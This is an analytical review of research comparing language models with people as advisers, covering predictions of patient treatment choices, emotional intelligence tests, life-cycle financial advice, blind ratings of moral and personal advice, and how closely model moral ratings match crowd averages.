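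The few direct tests of language models are encouraging, but they were small or easy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Tina Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 was given patients' answers to some sample questions and correctly predicted about 70% of their other treatment choices. Using more than ten sample questions improved its accuracy only a little. However, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which people had similar preferences, so it was unclear whether the models could predict the choices of people who differ from one another. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people each trained an agent based on GPT-4o to decide about resuscitation for them in five situations. The agents agreed with them 86.7% of the time, but 15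 volunteers are too few to show how the agents would do with patients in general.

### When the prediction differs from the person

Both sides of the medical dispute want treatment to follow the patient's own wishes. Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction should rank below instructions the patient has given. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that such instructions are more than evidence of what someone would choose. A patient who refuses a ventilator in writing has made a choice, much as she would by signing a contract, and a model's correct prediction that she would refuse is not a choice.

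Tests of this kind count the person's answer as correct by definition, so an AI can at best tie with the person. They therefore can't support a sovereign AI, which would override people who can still say what they want. For example, a perfect digital twin of the user who wants to resign tomorrow would also want to resign, for the same good or bad reasons. A model that advised waiting because of the down payment would score lower, even if waiting was better for the user.

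Life satisfaction is closer to what is good for a person than their wishes are, and people often forecast their own feelings badly, so an AI could in principle predict their satisfaction better than they can. But Pataranutaporn's models estimated how satisfied people already were, and were not tested against people's own forecasts of how satisfied they would be after a choice.

The twins' hyper-rationality shows the same difficulty in reverse. Zhang and Ma included a question about whether to accept a vaccine, designed to reveal a bias toward doing nothing even when acting is less risky. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but in five of the models, only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused. These answers were very poor predictions of what people would do. They might still have been good advice, but showing that would require a standard for a good decision that didn't come from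 the participants' own answers.

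## Tests with a fixed answer key

An AI can beat people on a test whose makers decided in advance which answers are right. The best-known results of this kind come from tests of emotional intelligence, which measure how well someone understands emotions and knows what to do about them.

### Five tests of emotional intelligence

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, and the weakest, Gemini, averaged 76%. People averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests.

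| Test | What it asks | Original human sample | Later sample of adults | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Which action would help most | 52% (112 students) | 69% (short version) | 78% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | What someone most likely feels | 60% (200 students) | 63% (short version) | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | Which two emotions someone feels | 67% (180 online workers) | 68% | 85% |
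| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | What to think when upset at work | 56% (149 students and university staff) | 54% | 86% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | How to treat an upset colleague or client | 45% (same 149) | 54% | 75% |

Most of the test-takers behind the 56% were at universities and in their early twenties, so it is a poor estimate of how adults in general would do. For another part of the study, Schlegel and colleagues recruited 467 British and American adults, with an average age in the late thirties, who averaged 62% on the original tests. These adults did much better than the students on the emotion management test, which cuts the models' lead on it from 26 points to 9, although the adults took a shorter version. The models still led by 15 to 32 points on the other four tests.

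### Who decides the right answer

In one item from the emotion management test, Surbhi starts a job where he knows nobody and finds that no one is particularly friendly. Test-takers choose the most effective of four actions: having fun with his friends outside work, concentrating on doing his work well, making an effort to talk to people and be friendly, or leaving for a job with a better environment. A group of experts decided the answers, and for this item they presumably chose making an effort to talk to people and be friendly.

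That is sensible advice for most new employees. But a reader can't tell from the item whether Surbhi's colleagues are just reserved or are bullying him, or whether he has another job offer. A friend who knew that the same team had driven out the last two newcomers might tell him to leave, and the test would mark that answer wrong.

The answer key for the emotion understanding test comes from appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion follows from a particular way of judging an event. People feel pride, for example, when they reach a goal by their own actions. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an item in which Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years, unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion. The correct answer is joy, and both pride and relief are wrong. Pride is presumably wrong because the news is a surprise, but a real person who had worked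 towards promotion for years could easily feel proud.

The answer key for the Geneva test on managing other people's emotions comes from a theory of conflict management. The theory describes five strategies, such as compromise and avoidance, and specifies when each is appropriate. Each strategy is the right answer in four of the 20 items. The test on regulating one's own emotions divides thoughts into helpful and unhelpful ones. In one item, a boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project. You get full marks for accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and for remembering the client's praise. You lose marks for thinking that your boss is always unfair and that you should consider quitting if it continues, because the theory behind this test counts blaming others as unhelpful. But if your boss really is always unfair, considering quitting could be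 the more useful thought.

A high score on these tests shows that a model agrees with the people who wrote the key about typical people. *The Personalization Trap* shows how much the tests depend on leaving out individual differences. Fang and colleagues wanted questions whose answers should be the same for everyone, so they asked nine people to flag any where the right answer might reasonably depend on someone's background. They then dropped nine of the 42 questions in one test and nine of the 44 in another.

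They then gave 15 models the remaining questions about understanding emotions, with and without a profile of the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% when the user was well off and well connected, and 77% when the user was disadvantaged. The lower scores reflect mistakes, because the profile described the user and the questions were about other people, such as Kevin. They suggest that a model with a long memory of its user can give that memory too much weight. But a test like this can't show whether a model uses personal facts well when they are relevant.

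Other answer keys are open to similar objections. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) cites a study in which people found some of a model's "wrong" answers on the emotion understanding test reasonable. It also objects that the test requires only naming an emotion, not judging whether any action would help.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

The full item lists for three of the five tests are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the models got their highest average on the test of regulating one's own emotions, whose items are copyrighted and harder to find. Those items could still have been in the training data.

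The second part of the study is less relevant to this question than it may seem. Schlegel and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 the right answers to the items it had missed, then asked it to write new items and answers for each test. Another 434 people compared the 105 new scenarios with the originals and rated 12% as very similar to at least one original (5 or more out of 7), so ChatGPT-4 had mostly not just reworded the old items. The 467 adults then took both versions of a test, averaging 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions. People who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46).

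This is good evidence that ChatGPT-4 can apply the ideas behind a test to situations it makes up. But it had just worked through the original tests and learned their answers, and only people took the new ones, so the results don't show how a model does on unfamiliar items. Scores also varied more between tests than the overall average suggests. People scored 93% on the new emotion management items, which were mostly very easy, but only 47% on the new items about blended emotions. On some of those, few people chose the answer ChatGPT-4 had marked as correct. Either most people misunderstood the emotions or ChatGPT-4 did, and the scores don't show which.

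An earlier study, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), guarded against memorization more directly by using a teamwork test with an unpublished answer key. Each of the test's 12 situations offers four possible actions, and test-takers pick the best and the worst. To make the key, 109 experts rated how effective each action would be. Scores range from −24 to 24, and guessing would average 0.

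| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com's assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
| 276 applicants for pilot training | 14.2 |
| Gemini | 13.9 |

The applicants were well educated and had a strong reason to do their best, and such applicants tend to score higher on these tests than most people. Three of the chatbots still clearly outscored them, and the other two scored about the same.

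The chatbots also made some odd mistakes. In one situation, none of them chose the action the experts considered best in ten attempts each, while 59% of the applicants did. Gemini and the You.com assistant sometimes called the same action the best in one run and the worst in another. Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest that users may need to ask several times to get reliable advice.

Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, tried to limit memorization by using the Russian version of a well-known test, since models have seen less Russian text. On a scale where the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, GPT-4 scored between 117 and 128 over three runs for understanding emotions, but only 103 to 110 for managing them, the skill closest to giving advice. GPT-4's lead over people in managing emotions was much larger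 in the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, so a model's apparent lead depends partly on the test.

### Newer models and fresh questions

Newer models have not scored close to 100% on questions like these. For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote new items in Chinese and English and tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini had the best average on the items with a fixed answer, at 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. These scores are lower than the 81% partly because on many items the model had to pick from a list of 62 emotions. The models were especially bad at naming emotions that a speaker was hiding, and none got more than 38% of these right in English.

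Some of the answers in this test are also debatable. In one item, you are the best man at a friend's wedding and saw the groom being promiscuous at his bachelor party. You don't know what the couple have agreed about such things. The day before the wedding, the bride, who is also a close friend, asks whether you noticed anything unusual. The correct answer is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if she has serious doubts. Telling her the truth and suggesting that she talk to the groom are both marked wrong, though many thoughtful people would choose one of them.

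In April 2026, *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026) tested six free chatbots, including versions of GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a practice paper on professional dilemmas for British doctors applying for specialist training. The chatbots averaged 66%. They got 80% of the marks when they had to pick the three best actions from a list, but only 57% when they had to rank every action.

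Much of that gap comes from the format. Random guessing would score about 38% on the first type of question and 21% on the second, and swapping two neighbouring actions in a ranking loses two marks. The official answers have been online since 2023, so they could have been in the models' training data, though if so, the models evidently hadn't memorised them well. Ahmed and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results can't show whether the chatbots' judgment was better than a doctor's.

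All these tests used written text. Vzorin and colleagues left out the sections with photographs because GPT-4 couldn't handle images well at the time, and Schlegel and colleagues didn't use the part of the Geneva test that measures how well people read nonverbal cues. Written tests don't measure the ability to hear strain in someone's voice, as a friend across the table from Surbhi could.

### An economic model as the key

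Financial advice allows a more exact kind of answer key. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's advice with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save and spend over their lives. In the theory, a person chooses how much to spend in each year *t*, written cₜ, to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

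Σ βᵗ × cₜ^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The number γ measures how much the person dislikes risk, and β is the weight they give to next year's spending relative to this year's. Each extra dollar spent in a year adds less benefit than the one before it, so the person does better to spread spending fairly evenly, by saving in good years and using the savings after losing a job or retiring.

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, they took a request from someone in a similar situation, inserted the simulated person's figures, sent it to GPT-5.2, and assumed that the simulated person followed the advice.

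The advice was better than what most people were doing. More than a fifth of the respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings, while almost everyone who followed GPT-5.2 had more than that by age 30. A third of the respondents owned no stocks. GPT-5.2 put nearly everyone into diversified stock funds and reduced the share in stocks after about age 45, as the theory recommends.

GPT-5.2 did worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of savings. In the economic model, spending hardly fell. Ruth, who has saved enough for about a year without work, could therefore be told to leave much of that money untouched after losing her job. GPT-5.2 was also too cautious with retirees. More than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings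 a year, a popular rule of thumb, while almost nobody in the economic model withdrew so little. It rarely told people to rebalance their investments after prices changed.

A detailed request written by the researchers improved the advice about job loss and retirement, but not the advice about rebalancing. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash had much the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-5.2.

The economic model determines only part of what is good for a saver, because β and γ describe what that person cares about. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's advice fits the theory best if β is 1.034, which would give spending at age 70 about 2.7 times the weight of spending at 40. They consider this unrealistically patient, but the advice could still be right for some savers, such as those who want to leave money to their children, which the model doesn't include. It could also make sense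 if people tend to save less than they are told to, because a high target would then bring them closer to the right amount.

A 25-year-old respondent wrote that they struggled to justify spending money and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. GPT-5.2 suggested putting $300 to $600 a month, to start, into a separate account for fun, and requiring themselves to spend the money or put it towards a bigger experience. The advice seems thoughtful, but the economic model can score only the amounts, not whether the account would help someone who feels guilty about spending.

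The model is also little help in deciding how advice should differ between people. Adding "I am a woman" rather than "I am a man" to the same request lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point that year. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that Choukhmane considers some differences reasonable, because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, but says there is no accepted standard for how large they should be.

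### From test scores to helping someone

Mittelstädt and colleagues cite research linking people's scores on tests of social judgment to job performance, teamwork, and helpful and empathic behaviour. *Measuring Emotion Perception Ability Using AI-Generated Stimuli* cites studies in which people who are better at reading emotions earn more and do better in negotiations, though that skill involves faces, voices and bodies rather than written stories. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* reports correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between people's scores on different tests of recognizing and understanding emotions, so even in people the tests seem to measure a shared skill only imperfectly.

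These links may not hold for language models. A person who knows that Surbhi should be friendly has usually learned it by dealing with people, and probably has some of the patience and tact needed to help him. A model can learn the same answer from text without having those skills. Mittelstädt and colleagues similarly caution that a high-scoring chatbot may not behave more helpfully elsewhere.

Lv and colleagues gave nine models items with fixed answers and also compared the models' replies to upset users on qualities such as understanding and natural wording. GPT-5 had the second-best test average in both Chinese and English, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had a much lower test average, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3 in each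 language. With so few models, that is consistent with no relationship, but it gives no reason to expect that the model with the best test score will give the best reply to someone in distress.

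## Blind ratings of moral and personal advice

Writing advice that helps someone is different from choosing the right answer from a list. In most blind ratings of written advice, language models score as well as human advisers or better. It is less clear what raters are responding to, and whether their approval is good evidence that the advice is right.

### Explaining why something is wrong

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral explanations by GPT-4 and by students. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Some of the acts did harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint for drug money, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer about each act.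 The researchers used GPT-4's first answer about each act, limited to 600 characters. They then asked 299 American adults to compare the ten pairs of answers, and analysed the responses of 286. Nearly all of them assumed that people had written all the answers.

The participants judged GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the student's, and agreed with them more. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The effect size was large (r = 0.64), but this measure mostly reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. On average, the pairs in which a participant agreed more with GPT-4 outnumbered those in which they agreed more with the student by only about two in ten.

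Both answers condemn the robbery. The student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 cited the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Because the verdicts are the same, someone who prefers GPT-4's answer prefers its explanation. That preference is weak evidence that GPT-4 can help a person who doesn't know what to do.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues published a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated the model's moral explanations as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by other participants.

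### Against advice columnists

Advice columnists are a harder comparison than students, and they answer real people's problems. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's replies with the columnists' own on 50 letters from ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. Each of 404 online participants read one letter with both replies. Most thought GPT-4's reply was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall. The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one of the replies, but participants could not reliably say which.

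Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to rate advice from GPT-4o and from one columnist, the philosopher Appiah, on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder reports no significant difference in nuance.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. They avoided this by testing GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its style would resemble his. In autumn 2023, they recruited 100 online participants, 69 Wharton business students and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi).

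Some of these people rated the usefulness of single replies from 1 to 7. GPT-4's replies averaged 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a standardized effect size of 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Others read both replies to a letter and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time.

| Who chose | Share choosing GPT-4's advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
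| Business students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Experts | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| Everyone | 57% | 50% to 64% |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true preferences that would fit the data. The experts' interval is very wide because only 11 of them chose between GPT-4 and Appiah. Of the others, one never responded and six scored single replies. The experts' choices would fit anything from a clear preference for Appiah to a strong preference for GPT-4. Meincke and colleagues conclude that experts valued the two equally, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall figure of 57% comes mainly from the online participants.

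In a Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to rate replies to letters about mental health and relationships in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. The replies came from GPT-4 and from the newspaper's columnists, who were psychologists, psychotherapists or psychiatrists. GPT-4, which had 20 earlier columns to draw on, scored 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality, and the columnists scored 3.21. That gap could be due to chance, but GPT-4's lead on two of three measures of empathy was more reliable. The researchers had planned for at least 64 clinicians but ran out of time and money. They also used only six letters, four of them answered by the same columnist, so the result may depend a lot on that columnist.

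### Against the best of Reddit

A model might give better advice than a single columnist but not beat the best idea from a large crowd. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tested this with 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline with more than two million members. For each request, they took the comment with the most votes and another that users had ranked highly, and added replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters were teachers, coaches, counsellors, human resources staff or people in similar jobs. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but admit that the term may not technically apply.

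The raters scored both models' replies higher than the top Reddit comments for effectiveness, clarity, support and fit with the person's situation, and also ranked them higher overall. Some of the Reddit posts could have been in the models' training data, so the researchers tested GPT-4o on 20 newer posts. They found the same pattern, but the only raters in that check were three of the researchers.

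GPT-4o scored slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5 seemed less eager to please. When the raters ranked the replies, the difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was the better adviser. But GPT-5 was considerably better at tasks such as mathematics, and the raters saw no matching improvement in its advice.

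### Style, length and polish

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study by Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's apparent advantage to its writing style. Christian Terwiesch, who helped run the experiment with Appiah's column, told *Scientific American* that the appeal of an AI's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can convince people that the advice is good.

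Length can't fully explain why people preferred GPT-4's advice to the columnists'. In the first survey by Howe and colleagues, GPT-4's replies averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142. When the researchers repeated the survey with 401 new participants and limited GPT-4 to the columnists' length, people still preferred its replies on every measure. In the comparison with Appiah, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which according to The Decoder could explain part of its lead but not all of it.

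A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues further supports the style explanation. They had an AI edit the top Reddit comments on 25 of the posts in two ways. In one version, the AI looked for gaps and filled them. It was told to make only small changes, but the average comment grew from 113 words to 317. In the other version, the AI made only changes that the earlier raters had asked for, and the comments averaged 120 words. A new group of 49 raters ranked these comments alongside edited versions of GPT-4o's replies. The long versions of the Reddit comments came first overall, and the short versions came last.

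The extra 200 words presumably included some useful suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of polish from the effect of added content. But the Reddit users' ideas evidently could compete with GPT-4o's once an AI had written them up at length. Some of GPT-4o's original lead may therefore have come from thoroughness and presentation, which busy people commenting for free have little reason to provide.

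In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tried the opposite and made an AI's writing rougher. The researchers, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its reasons. Overall, they did not prefer the human answers. They agreed more with the human answers about choices that had no moral stakes, and more with the AI's about the most disturbing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. When the researchers shortened the AI's answers and added typing errors, 77 new participants did not favour the AI in those dilemmas.

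This fits the style explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The rougher answers came from the older version of GPT-3.5, and its lead in the disturbing dilemmas could have been due to chance. Length and typing errors also did not predict whether people agreed with an answer. The verdicts may have mattered more than the style. The newer version was less likely than people to approve of harming someone in these dilemmas, and participants tended to reject answers that weighed some lives against others.

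Style has some value in advice because a clear, respectful reply is easier to understand and act on. A letter writer might reasonably prefer such a reply.

### When people know or guess the author

People who consult a chatbot know they are talking to an AI, and many say they would prefer a human. In the two surveys by Howe and colleagues, 77% and 85% of participants wanted a human to answer their own questions, although most had just preferred GPT-4's reply to someone else's question.

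Meincke and colleagues studied this reluctance in their main experiment, in which 642 people read letters to The Ethicist. One group saw only the letters, and 27% of the time they said they would rather have advice from an AI such as ChatGPT than from a human expert. A second group saw both replies with the authors' names and chose GPT-4's 47% of the time. A third group saw the replies without names and chose GPT-4's 54% of the time.

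The researchers conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is, but they acknowledge that the rise from 27% to 47% may come partly from a change of question. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the others said which of two replies was more useful. Someone could want a human adviser and still find a particular AI reply more useful. The comparison between replies with and without a named source doesn't have this problem, and it shows that labelling the source changed the result by about seven percentage points.

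In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose GPT-4's advice less often after reading it. These dilemmas, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended, were less emotional than the others. Here Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

Other researchers asked people to guess the author of each reply. The Swedish clinicians guessed correctly only 45% of the time, but about 94% of the time they preferred the reply they believed was the expert's. Garcia and colleagues likewise found that people agreed less with answers they believed were an AI's, whoever had written them. These results may not show prejudice against AI, because the participants read the replies before guessing, and their opinion of a reply could have caused the guess. If they expected an AI to give worse advice, they would have attributed whichever reply they disliked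 to the AI. The Reddit study also fits poorly with a strong prejudice, since raters ranked the models' replies higher and then correctly marked many of them as AI-written.

Experiments where researchers control the label are more informative. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated ChatGPT's advice more positively than human advice when they believed a person had written it, but not when they knew it was ChatGPT's. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people AI-written advice on everyday conflicts between their own interests and other people's, and attributed it to either an AI or a human philosopher. Participants trusted the philosopher more, but the advice changed their minds equally often under either label. People may therefore say they distrust an AI but still follow its advice.

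Two further experiments by Landes and colleagues weaken the case for treating people's acceptance of advice as evidence of its quality. In one, participants first talked to an AI that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate and irrelevant advice. The AI that had given bad advice was afterwards just as persuasive as the one that had given sensible advice. In the other, the AI supported its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Absurd reasons seem to have put people off, but good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Participants apparently followed advice that seemed good enough, without relying much on the argument for it.

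### Picking out the facts that matter

People who write to an advice column do part of the adviser's work by choosing which facts to include. People who write test cases often do even more of it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and argue that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments about carefully prepared cases.

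Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with ordinary people on 24 moral cases. They took 12 from earlier research, in which the moral problem was easy to spot. They prepared another 12 themselves, scattering the relevant facts among irrelevant details and avoiding words that would give the problem away. Both the models and the people listed the morally relevant facts, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Nearly 600 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

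The researchers turned these comparisons into a score for each model, β, with the ordinary people's answers fixed at 0. The probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A β of 0 gives a probability of 50%. For listing the relevant facts, the scores convert to these probabilities:

| Model | Cases from earlier research | New cases with irrelevant details |
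|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the cases from earlier research, no model did clearly worse than people on any measure. On the new cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant facts, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them. All six models were about as good as people at explaining why facts mattered and at drawing conclusions, so they mostly had trouble noticing what was important. The gaps were modest, and newer models may have closed them.

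The raters were still members of the public, so a model could lose because its list was less convincing, not because it had missed something. Kilov and colleagues suspect that style influenced these raters too, and suggest having a model rewrite the human answers so that they all read alike. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers, which did no better than those of ordinary people. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps raters without that training don't recognise when it does. The second possibility would support Gary Marcus's objection in Scientific American to relying on online crowd workers.

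### What the raters could not know

In all the studies that used letters or posts, each adviser replied once, without being able to ask questions first. Suppose Ruth writes to a columnist about helping her father but doesn't mention that her brother lives ten minutes away from him. Neither the columnist nor the AI can ask who else could help, and a rater who sees only Ruth's letter can't tell that both replies overlook the easiest solution. A reply of three good questions might help Ruth most, but it would probably score badly for completeness.

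Kilov and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at identifying missing information in the new cases, but worse at finding the relevant facts it already had. Asking people to choose between finished replies does little to measure the ability to identify missing information, and removes much of the advantage of an adviser who knows the person. Howe's columnists were strangers to the letter writers, just as GPT-4 was, so the studies can't show whether an AI gives better advice than a sister or an old friend.

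The raters also did not know the people they were judging for. Kumar and colleagues asked them whether each reply suited the recipient's "unique situation or needs", but the raters knew only what was in the post. Meincke and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the letter writer, and people who do that may judge by their own values. If most of them would put family before career, they will tend to prefer the reply that tells Ruth to move, whatever she cares about most. One advantage of using strangers is that they are not the ones being flattered when a reply flatters Ruth.

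The raters also could not know what happened to anyone who took the advice. Kumar and colleagues came closest to asking about this. They told raters to imagine that the person had followed each reply consistently for several months, and to rank the replies by how much good they would do. With these instructions, the models' lead over the Reddit comments grew. But the raters were using a single post to predict how a stranger would fare, and people often mispredict even their own feelings. The researchers did not follow up with the people who wrote the posts, so they could not check the ranking against actual outcomes.

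## AI moral verdicts compared with the judgment of many people

People who rate written advice also react to how well it reads. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing only the model's verdict, such as a numerical rating of how wrong an act was, with the verdicts of many people. On simple cases, language models have matched the average verdict very closely. The average of many people's judgments is often more accurate than a typical individual's, so a close match could be a sign of good moral judgment, but it can also have a simpler explanation.

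### Why an average often beats its members

Suppose three friends guess how many months Ruth will need to find a job if she moves near her father. They guess 2, 6 and 7, which average 5, and she finds one after 6 months.

| Guess | Squared distance from the true value (6) | Squared distance from the average guess (5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Average of the column | 5.67 | 4.67 |

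The average guess is off by one month, so its squared error is 1. The three numbers fit an identity that holds for any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread
1 = 5.67 − 4.67

The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. It can't be negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The average guess doesn't beat every friend's guess, since one friend was exactly right and another was as close as the average, but nobody knew beforehand which friend to trust.

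The identity doesn't guarantee an accurate average, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that everyone shares. If each friend had guessed ten months more, their average would have been nine months too long, and the identity would be 81 = 85.67 − 4.67.

If the same friends rate how wrong it would be for Ruth to stay where she is and pay for a carer, from 0 to 10, and again answer 2, 6 and 7, the spread is still 4.67. But the spread is the only part of the identity that anyone can compute, because nobody can look up how wrong the act really is. The average of 5 could be exactly right, or the true value could be 2, in which case the average has a squared error of 9 and the friend who answered 2 was right. The ratings are the same in both cases, so a study that compares a model with people's average moral rating measures how far the model is from the crowd, and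 we need some other reason to think that the crowd is right.

### Matching the crowd without moral insight

A person's moral ratings reflect a view they share with others, plus some personal noise from their mood, careless reading or unusual values. If noise makes up half the variance in one person's ratings, and it is unrelated to anyone else's, that person's correlation with the consensus is:

√(shared variance / total variance) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

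If ten such people averaged their ratings, the noise variance would shrink to a tenth, and the correlation would rise to √(1 / 1.1), or about 0.95. A language model has learned from the writing of far more than ten people. If its verdicts are something like a blend of those people's views, it can match the crowd better than almost any individual does, even if it knows nothing about morality that they don't.

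A model that matched the judgment of many people would also repeat every error they share. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A model trained on the writing of that time could have matched the consensus almost perfectly and been badly wrong. Today's models also learn from the writing of only part of humanity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere.

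In the best-known early study, from 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could stand in for people in experiments.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, to change its meaning a lot. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. GPT-4o-mini's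 ratings hardly changed for some of the reworded scenarios.

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 |
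| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |

On average, the rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments, came closer to people, with shifts of 1.18 and 1.25 points. The correlations fell partly because people's average ratings of the reworded acts were much closer together, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. But that can't explain why a model would approve equally of freeing the innocent and the guilty.

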